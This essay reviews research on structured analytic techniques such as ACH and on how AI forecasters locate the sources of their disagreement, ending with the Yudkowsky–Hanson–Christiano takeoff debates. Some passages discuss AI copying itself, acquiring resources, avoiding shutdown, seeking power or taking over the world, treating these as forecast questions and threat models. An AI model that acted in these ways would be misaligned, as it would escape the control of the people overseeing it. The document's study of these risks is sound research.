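Real intelligence evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian university graduates evidence in the form analysts usually see. They had to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and two informants rated for reliability.

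The six cases came in mirror-image pairs. In one case, the background check and a doubtful informant pointed to a street artist, while a completely reliable informant pointed to a gang member. In the matching case, the two labels were swapped. Anyone who gave a 70 percent chance of a gang member in one should have given a 70 percent chance of a street artist in the other. On average, people's answers differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance. ACH did not improve results on any of the other consistency tests the researchers applied to both groups.

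People using ACH also favored a source's claim in their tables when they considered the source no better than a coin toss. Such a source had about a third as much influence as one they considered certain to be right. Before seeing the cases, participants had estimated how often each kind of source would be right.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports an experiment with the same problem of repeated evidence that made Curveball's hundred reports so misleading. Two of the clues always occurred together, so the second added nothing to the first. People using ACH tended to score them as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

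The same experiment tested a method that breaks Bayes' rule into smaller judgments, and it didn't improve accuracy either. Replacing the pluses and minuses in an ACH table with likelihood ratios corrects the arithmetic, but people still have to supply sensible probabilities.

Training in probability may help more. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53 percent chose the one they had called more probable in all eight problems. The figure rose to 83 percent after brief training with diagrams that show probabilities as counts of people.

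In another experiment, in 2019, Martha Whitesmith gave participants a realistic intelligence case. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed six experiments on ACH in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They concluded that it does little or nothing overall to improve the quality of judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might help. Mandel also co-wrote the tribe and graffiti studies and the one on repeated evidence, so much of the case against ACH comes from one group of researchers. However, Whitesmith and the *Iowa* team worked separately, and they didn't find the promised benefit either, except among the people without experience in the *Iowa* study.

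### Reasons to expect inconsistency

Before most of these results appeared, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in a 2018 article that structured techniques could make analysis worse in two ways. One is overcorrection. A technique that makes overconfident analysts more cautious can leave other analysts too cautious, and an agency that measures only overconfidence won't notice.

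The techniques can also add random error, or noise, because every step requires another judgment, and people may make each one differently from one day to the next. Intelligence agencies usually assume that someone who follows written steps will be more consistent than someone who relies on intuition. Chang and colleagues called the agencies' failure to consider this noise "noise neglect". The results fit their argument fairly well, since ACH users were less consistent in the tribe task and probably in the graffiti task too.

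Mandel and colleagues give an example of how the scoring can go wrong. Three analysts agree that five items of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. Each scores A at −1 five times, for a total of −5. They differ only over how strong evidence must be to deserve −2. One analyst gives B three scores of −2, totaling −6, and so prefers A. Another gives B two scores of −2 and one of −1, which produces a tie. The third gives B three scores of −1, totaling −3, and prefers B. All three understand the evidence the same way, but their tables make them appear to disagree about the answer.

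### Why Coulthart's review was more favorable

Stephen Coulthart reached a much more positive conclusion in a dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and in a 2017 article on the same 12 techniques. Coulthart drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In the article, Coulthart rates the evidence for ACH as highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues consider that rating unwarranted.

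Timing is part of the explanation, since the British, Canadian and Whitesmith experiments all came out after the article. But the two sides also defined success differently. Coulthart's main findings are that working face to face makes groups less creative, that weighing evidence well matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and that conflict tends to improve analysis. Mandel and colleagues note that most earlier studies of ACH tested whether people became less biased, and almost none measured how accurate people's probabilities were.

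A technique can improve how people judge evidence without making their conclusions more accurate. In the *Iowa* experiment, people without experience judged new evidence more evenly when they used ACH. A reviewer could reasonably count that as a success, but it doesn't show that they came closer to the true cause of the explosion. In the tribe experiment, analysts became much better at judging the evidence without becoming more accurate.

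The two sides largely agree about the rule that distinguishes ACH, which is to seek disconfirming evidence. Coulthart's finding that weighing evidence matters more counts against this rule, and most of the British analysts ignored it.

The evidence on other techniques also depends on the standard used to judge them. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy didn't necessarily lead people to reexamine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already held. That could be true even if Coulthart is right that conflict improves analysis, because an argument can improve a report without changing its author's mind. Artner and colleagues also mention two experiments by Tetlock in which people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare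 officials for several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

Artner and colleagues used yet another standard in a pilot study for RAND's 2016 report. They read 63 publications by American intelligence agencies, 18 of which showed signs of a structured technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. The study didn't check whether any of the forecasts came true. The same reviewers identified the techniques and judged the analysis, so their opinion of the techniques may have influenced what they found.

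The intelligence agencies could have done more to find out whether these techniques work. Heuer wrote in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically. Artner and colleagues later found in their RAND report that the community had still made little effort to do so. They suggested running controlled experiments under realistic conditions and regularly reviewing what the agencies publish.

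### What defenders of the techniques say

Defenders object that the laboratory tasks are too neat, because analysts at work don't receive a complete list of hypotheses and exact percentages for every item of evidence. Dhami and colleagues reply that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a hard one. That reply isn't quite convincing, because the CIA's primer recommends ACH for large amounts of data, and a table may be most useful when an analyst has too much evidence to remember. A task with a list of twelve traits hardly tests that. The *Iowa* experiment comes closer, with 60 items and conflicting experts, and it found that ACH had no clear effect on experienced analysts. Nobody seems to have tested ACH on a problem with hundreds of items over several weeks.

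Another objection is that participants had too little training. The British analysts had half a day, and the graffiti participants had one slide and instructions as they went along. Only 5 of the 25 British analysts followed the central rule, so their results are better evidence of how ACH works when analysts use it in their own way than of how it works as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues accept this distinction. But more training might not be enough, because in a 2007 study army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after repeated instruction. Official manuals also depart from Heuer's method. In a British defense handbook's version, analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so supporting evidence counts as well.

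It is unclear whether analysts lack the time to use structured techniques, though almost everyone RAND interviewed complained that the techniques take too long. When Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used the techniques, but analysts under more time pressure were not detectably less likely to use them. Analysts who had training and thought the techniques were valuable used them more.

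The best argument for ACH may be that it lets readers check an analyst's reasoning, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. Heuer recommended it for controversial issues because the table leaves an audit trail, a record of what the analyst considered and how they reached a judgment. A reader who rejects the conclusion can look for the row where the reasoning went wrong.

But an audit trail is useful only if it records the reasoning that led to the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts using ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables. In the comparison group, the researchers could check the reasoning of 16 analysts, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched it. The nine mismatched tables wouldn't show a reader why those analysts chose a particular tribe. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the final conclusion with the table and explaining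 any difference in writing.

### Accuracy and disagreement

People who want to separate disagreements about when AI takeoff comes from disagreements about what kind of change it is need to know where two forecasters differ, even if both turn out to be wrong. Averaging made the recalibrated answers in the tribe experiment even more accurate, but it removes this information. If one forecaster gives human-level AI by 2032 a probability of 10 percent and another gives it 90 percent, their average is 50 percent, the same as if both had said 50 percent.

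Recalibration is more useful here, because splitting a question into parts can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters have identical views. An interviewer asks one of them for the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032, and she says 40 percent. The interviewer asks the other for the chance that it arrives by then in each of three ways: with people driving progress, with AI driving it at a steady pace, and with AI driving it at an increasing pace. If the unpacking effect is as strong as it was among the British analysts, the three answers might add up to 60 or 70 percent. The forecasters would seem to disagree about timing, although only the questions differed. To avoid this, the interviewer should ask both forecasters about every combination of date and process, including later dates, and adjust each set of answers to add up to 100 percent.

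The ACH group was much better at recognizing which evidence distinguishes one hypothesis from another, which is the skill people most need to find the source of a disagreement. The method did badly at adding up the scores, but two forecasters could compare their tables, as Heuer recommended, without calculating a total. The example of the three analysts suggests that they should write probabilities in the cells, since people can mean different things by −1 and −2.

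Whether this would work is mostly a guess. Heuer thought ACH could help analysts understand their differences and argue about them less personally, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence for that. The closest test is *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Groups whose members started with different views showed less bias than groups whose members agreed. That is a reason to bring opponents together, but the study can't show whether ACH helped, because every group used it. It measured bias and how much of the information each group covered, but not whether members found out what they disagreed about.

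One of the CIA papers that Artner and colleagues reviewed used a Team A/Team B exercise to argue for two different political futures for a country. It didn't say whether the CIA's analysts actually disagreed or had only taken sides for the exercise, and it gave no indicators that would show which future was coming.

Researchers could test whether a technique finds disagreements by giving two people different briefings on an invented technology, so that they should disagree about when it will arrive, what drives its progress, or both. Some pairs would use a shared table, and others would just talk for the same length of time. Each person would then describe what the other believed and where their views differed, and the researchers would compare these descriptions with the briefings. They could score the answers the same day, whereas testing the accuracy of AI takeoff forecasts might take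 decades.

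## What structured disagreement has shown among AI forecasters

Forecasters who disagree about AI have spent months trying to find out why. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records on short-term questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The organizers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

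The two groups' short-term forecasts were often much closer. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. (AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.) Their disagreement about extinction apparently didn't come mainly from different views of the next few years.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

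Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never really understood each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration the institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

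Over eight weeks, skeptics worked a median of 80 hours on the project and concerned participants a median of 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. Opinions hardly changed. The median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among skeptics and from 25 to 20 percent among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk, and GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project began.

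Each side could nevertheless list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement, although people can summarize an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report changing their beliefs more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent changed their beliefs somewhat, 24 percent did not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had run studies together, and nobody can run an experiment on what AI will have done by 2100.

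### Scoring a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the probability of a catastrophe if it didn't. For example, if someone puts the overall risk of a catastrophe at 20 percent, the chance of the event at 35 percent and the risk if it happens at 28 percent, then the risk if it doesn't happen must be about 15.7 percent, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20.

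Rosenberg and colleagues used these numbers to calculate two scores. "Value of information" measures how much one person can expect to change their mind after learning the answer to a question. "Value of discrimination" measures how much closer together or further apart two people can expect their views to move after learning it.

The question that did most to bring the groups together was about METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? The researchers compared every skeptic with every concerned participant, which makes 121 pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael:

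| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers report these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts of the event into a single probability of about 22 percent. Weighted by that probability, the gap between the two forecasters would average 21.7 points once the answer is known, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the researchers prefer, the best crux in the study removes about 5 percent of the disagreement. This small gain comes from the case where the testers find nothing and Yael worries less. If the testers do report the abilities, the two forecasters end up further apart than they started.

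Resolving a crux can close the gap between two people's forecasts when they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about how it would affect the risk. In an example from the same study, Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. Both would put it at 90 percent if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and below 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that will happen, so finding out would close nearly all of the gap.

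If two people give an event the same probability, they can't expect its outcome to narrow their gap, because each person's possible later forecasts must average out to the present one. Blake and Yael differ by a factor of about two on whether the testers will report the abilities, but by a factor of more than a hundred on the risk if the testers do report them. Most of their disagreement is therefore about something other than what the testers will report. In the same way, forecasters can assume a date for human-level AI and see what disagreement remains, and these scores could measure it.

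Forecasters answering the conditional questions can imagine different reasons for the same event, just as forecasters earlier imagined different reasons for an agreed date. If a government passes strict AI rules, the rules may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that AI has become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything the event would reveal about the world in 2030, not just its direct effect. They didn't ask about several events happening together. They also had so few participants that chance could have changed the ranking of many of the cruxes.

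### Sorting what divided the two groups

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned participants. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never".

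The figures don't establish that the groups agreed on timing and disagreed about the duration of takeoff. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2085 could both give it a 90 percent chance by 2100, so the groups' similar forecasts for 2100 may hide decades of difference in when they expect it. The other question is about AI's power, which can lag far behind its ability. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics or a shortage of useful training data. Others thought people might not put powerful AI to wide use. The median skeptic gave that outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long gap that skeptics expect between powerful AI and AI in charge as a question for further research.

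Rosenberg and colleagues didn't sort their findings by timing and kind, so the following classification is an interpretation:

| What divided the groups | What the disagreement concerns |
|---|---|
| How long AI will need to far exceed people in all relevant fields | Timing and duration together |
| Whether to expect slow change, as usual, or to look at what happened when more intelligent species arrived | Closest to kind |
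| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction | Neither |
| Whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI | Neither |
| How well society will respond to the danger | Neither, though a short takeoff leaves less time |
| How far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps | Neither |

Many of the rows concern neither when takeoff comes nor what kind of change it is, because the study was about catastrophe. Two people could agree on every detail of takeoff and still disagree about whether the resulting AI would be dangerous.

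The dispute about harm was partly about timing. When participants considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant put the chance at 40 percent and the median skeptic put it at 30 percent. The concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole period.

Two of the questions about 2030 were closely related to whether AI research will drive itself. The first was whether AI would create and deploy new AI software on its own. The median concerned participant gave this a 10 percent chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2 percent. The second was whether the computing power needed to match the best results in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month, which both groups tended to treat as a sign that AI was improving itself. The concerned group gave this 15 percent and the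 skeptics 2 percent. The groups therefore differed considerably over whether such a process would start by 2030, but learning the answer to either question would remove only about 1.5 percent of the median pair's disagreement about catastrophe. It might remove much more of a disagreement about takeoff.

The groups disagreed even more sharply about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2 percent. The highest forecast among the skeptics was below the lowest among the concerned participants. Members of each group also disagreed with one another about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI useful enough to produce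 such growth would also be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that such growth would mean people had learned to control AI. Learning whether the growth will happen would probably widen the disagreement between the two groups.

The most informative question about 2030 for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the skeptics and five well-known AI safety researchers for the concerned group. The researchers' opinions would not move the median skeptic at all. A crux like this identifies whom someone trusts, but somebody still has to ask those people what would persuade them.

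### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows a larger group over time. The panel started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Participants answer new questions roughly every month for three years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", which is a very large effect but one that other technologies have had.

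LEAP's surveys have covered both process and dates. The fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, examined the idea that AI-driven improvements in AI development will cause an explosion of abilities. The eighth wave, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covered the date of AGI and, for the first time, repeated a question from the first wave. Keeping the same wording removes one of the problems that made older surveys hard to compare. Because panelists answer in several waves, the institute could check whether those who expect an explosion also expect AGI sooner, which separate averages for the two questions can't show.

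Later waves have been about consequences. The ninth, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included catastrophes and the decline of democracy. The tenth, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about possible benefits, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Forecasts like these can help governments prepare, but they don't explain why people disagree about whether progress will be rapid.

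One early LEAP question shows how easily survey results can be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and 77 percent "moderate" would give the same answer while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

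The scenarios also combined several questions that people need to separate. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 could write prizewinning novels and do years of research in days or weeks. A panelist might reject this scenario because they expect those abilities to come later, or because they expect AI to have them by 2030 but not to speed up research that much.

### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in published work instead of asking forecasters. They identify three cruxes:

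- The capability crux is whether today's methods, with more computing power and data, are enough to produce AGI.
- The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society.
- The takeoff crux is how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level on important cognitive tasks, and whether people will be able to see this in time to respond.

They also describe three types of forecaster, one of which covers a wide range of views:

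| Type | Date | View of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | AI-driven research makes it short |
| Paradigm shift advocates, less skeptical | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s | Gradual |
| Paradigm shift advocates, more skeptical | AGI in the 2050s or later | Too early to ask |
| Economic skeptics | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Perhaps fast in laboratories, without reaching the economy quickly |

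Part of the spread in dates comes from differing definitions, because the economic skeptics are forecasting a different event from everyone else. But scaling maximalists and paradigm shift advocates also disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and definitions can't explain that gap.

The types also tie the date of AGI to the kind of takeoff. No type in the table combines AGI by 2030 with a slow takeoff, or AGI in 2055 with a fast one, although both combinations are internally consistent. Sarma and colleagues warn that real experts may hold mixed views, and *AI 2027* illustrates the problem. They present it as the most detailed statement of the scaling maximalist position, but elsewhere say that it may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

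Their capability crux affects the process of AI takeoff as well as its timing. Some critics think present systems lack abilities that AGI will need and can't invent the methods that would supply them. If they are right, people will have to make those discoveries, so AGI will come later and people will remain in charge of AI research for longer.

The takeoff crux combines disagreement about the speed of change with disagreement about its kind. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research slightly at first and dramatically later, over years, with visible effects along the way. On the rapid view, the same feedback compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside one company. On the "persistent bottleneck" view, superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because hardware, data or ideas are scarce.

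Someone can hold any of these views and still expect AI to take over the research. In the growth equation, people with different views can agree about the kind of change, that research effort will come to depend on the quality of AI software, but disagree about its speed, because they disagree about how strongly more effort speeds up progress and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Someone who expects people to keep doing the research would have to join the bottleneck camp, which also includes people who expect AI to do all of it.

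It would be clearer to ask separately whether anyone will notice a takeoff in time, because that depends on secrecy as well as speed. A three-year takeoff inside a secretive company could be harder to see than a one-year takeoff in public.

The scheme also needs some caution because language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review and made mistakes. Sarma and colleagues found nonexistent papers, misattributed quotations and overconfident claims in the drafts, and say they checked every citation. They noticed no consistent bias in the errors but recognized that the models might share blind spots. Checking citations can't show whether three cruxes are the right way to divide the debate. They describe the work as a synthesis, not original empirical research.

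### Finding disagreements in podcasts

Researchers can also use language models to look for disagreements in what people have already said. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises, with the premises sorted into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. It then used the models to look for incompatible premises in each pair of opposing arguments and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers.

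Optimistic and pessimistic speakers often reached conclusions that could both be true. The models compared pairs of these conclusions, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and judged whether one person could consistently hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs about existential risk, but in only 37 percent about jobs and 26 percent about human relationships.

On existential risk, speakers disagreed mainly about causal claims and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks gradual development and countermeasures will keep the danger manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. They agree about the current state of AI, and both consider extinction unacceptable. Their disagreement is over questions such as how fast AI's abilities will arrive and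 whether people could recover from a failure.

The division between forecasts and causal claims does not match the division between timing and kind. Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will eventually modify themselves counts as a forecast, but it describes a process and gives no date. An analyst would have to sort the premises again by whether they concern timing or kind. The distinction between root and derived disagreements would help, because a dispute about dates may disappear once two people agree on whether AI will speed up its own development.

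About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated and the models had to infer. A third of all causal premises were inferred this way. Some apparent disagreements may therefore come from the models' inferences, which the speakers were usually not there to correct. Koçak and colleagues say their method gives observers much of the same map as an adversarial collaboration. That seems fair for the broad finding that values aren't the main problem, but podcasts don't record how far a particular event would change someone's forecast.

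### Can forecasters name their own cruxes?

Adversarial collaborations depend on people knowing what their conclusions rest on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify what their own conclusions rest on. The models forecast 15 events on Metaculus and 59 games in an American college basketball tournament before anyone knew the results. Each model forecast each Metaculus event about 30 times and each game nine times. The researchers then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the factual questions on which they differed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They counted these questions as the model's actual cruxes.

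They also asked for predictions of the cruxes in advance. In the Metaculus test, the model predicting the cruxes was different from the one making the forecasts and hadn't seen the forecasting model's web search results. The basketball test was fairer, because the same model did both jobs and used the same scouting reports. Before one game, it predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over things like whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

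The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones worse than chance. Reber and colleagues combined the two lists, grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. When they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, the count was higher. Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance but still missed many cruxes.

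The "worse than chance" result is less damning than it sounds, because shuffling produces a lot of overlap. Suppose the two lists have 25 cruxes each and all 50 fall into matching pairs. After shuffling the list labels, about half of the pairs would contain one crux from each list, so real lists that overlapped in a third of the pairs would do worse than chance. The predictions also tended to be broad, as in the free-throw example, while many of the actual cruxes were specific facts, so the lists can fail to match partly because they describe the same concern at different levels of detail.

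Reber and colleagues mention another test, CruxBench, which scores a model's cruxes by how far prediction markets move when the answers come out. The best model did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.016 bits of information compared with 0.007 for a baseline that chose the time at random.

This does not show that people are equally bad at naming their cruxes, because a model's forecasts differ through random variation and, in some cases, different search results, while two human forecasters may hold different beliefs for decades. But the adversarial collaboration gives similar cause for caution, since six of the 33 questions that seemed most promising had no value of information for the median person in either group. The six included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.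 Poor wording explains some of these failures. Both groups cared about whether AI systems would seek power and resources, but two questions on that subject were among the six.

People who want to know whether they disagree about the timing of AI takeoff or the kind of change it will be should therefore not rely only on a list of cruxes written in advance. They could separately write out their full forecasts, several times if possible, and compare the reasoning. Even the scores in the adversarial collaboration are people's own predictions of how they would change their minds. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, when the researchers can ask the same participants whether their minds changed as they predicted.

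## The debates between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Robin Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a list of things he and Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to agree on. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and both expected its impact to be almost unprecedented. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Their expected dates could still have differed by decades, but neither of them treated the date as the thing to argue about.

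Hanson reasoned from economic history. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. Many people would contribute parts over decades or longer, buying and copying one another's improvements. Earlier in 2008, Hanson had argued from the beginnings of farming and industry that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might one day double in a week to a month. Growth would speed up enormously, but across a whole economy rather than inside one project.

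Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own help would make it far more capable than people within hours or at most a few years. He expected this because an AI could read its own code, copy itself and run experiments on the copies, which no person had ever done.

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had refuted Hanson. DeepMind's AlphaGo had overtaken the best human Go players, AlphaFold 2 had stunned specialists in protein folding, and the language model GPT-3 could do many tasks nobody had trained it for separately. Yudkowsky thought progress had been even sharper than he expected, and he counted that as his own mistake. Paul Christiano thought predictions based on Yudkowsky's view would have been more wrong than right over the same years. He argued that AlphaGo's jump was worth only a few years of progress and happened because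 a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. Neither of them cited probabilities written down in advance, so nobody can say how strongly the events favored one view.

### Chimpanzees, humans and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden takeoff is the step from chimpanzees to humans. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection adds few genes at a time, so he argues that a fairly small change to an apelike brain must have been enough to produce this difference. Selection favored ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, but the resulting brain could also design spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to a mind produce a large and very general gain in ability, and that AI developers could hit on one.

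Christiano replies in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly once it starts to matter. AI developers do care about usefulness and spend money on it, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that has designed brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one at the start.

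Yudkowsky answered that this shows only that AI might develop differently. Whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that such designs are possible. That is true, but developers might still reach one through many intermediate systems, each a little more general than the last. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, may follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

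In November 2021 he tried another version, about an investor who owns cheetahs, wants them to run faster and can copy any other species. The investor would envy falcons and ignore humans, who became the fastest animals only very late, when they built vehicles. Investors in robots might likewise ignore the line of research that leads to AGI until just before AGI takes over the world.

Christiano accepted the story but thought it answered the wrong question. He cared about when AI becomes good at designing robots or better AI, which could be long before it is the best robot. He argued that human evolution offers no evidence about this, because no animal ever contributed to the design of animals by natural selection. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at research, yet extremely valuable for it, years before it could take over. He conceded that evolution looked more like Yudkowsky's prediction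 in one respect, because a single species won and its nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind. He didn't think this carried over to companies, which can pool money, buy hardware and form large coalitions.

The discussion of cheetahs also raised the question of whether a human brain, adapted to an elephant's body, would beat ordinary elephants without using tools. Christiano thought it would, because he believed that the brains needed for science and for controlling a body are much alike. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was a crux. It could be one, because if general intelligence is useful early on in ordinary tasks, investors will notice it early.

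### The almost-critical pile

Christiano also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If a pile of uranium starts with a thousand neutrons and each produces 0.999 new ones on average, none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each produces 1.001, there are about 22 million.

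The example shows that a tiny difference in design can decide whether a process dies out or takes off, but the speed also depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a millisecond, and 173 years if it lasts three months, about as long as it can take to train a new AI model. An AI system might improve by far more than 0.1 percent per round, but the threshold alone isn't enough to predict whether a takeoff would last hours or decades. Ord's point about generation times applies here as well.

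Christiano also expected progress to become very fast. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If each continued to take half as long as the last, infinitely many of them would fit into a year. Christiano considered this smooth because a weaker system would have gone through each stage earlier. If the last system could explode in a day, some system years before could have done so in a month, and that one would have exploded first. However, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then one day started.

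### What each case rests on

None of the three carried out a key assumptions check, so the selection of premises below is an interpretation, as is the last column.

| Premise | Reply | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: progress comes from many small innovations that spread among developers | Yudkowsky: AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 owed their success to one team that knew how to combine the pieces | One project could pull far ahead |
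| Yudkowsky: general intelligence has a core that starts working when enough pieces are in place | Christiano: a version with a piece missing would already be useful | The jump disappears, but AI may still take over research |
| Yudkowsky: regulation and bureaucracy stop weaker AI from transforming the economy | Christiano: some countries will let people build factories, robots and chips | The economy may boom first |
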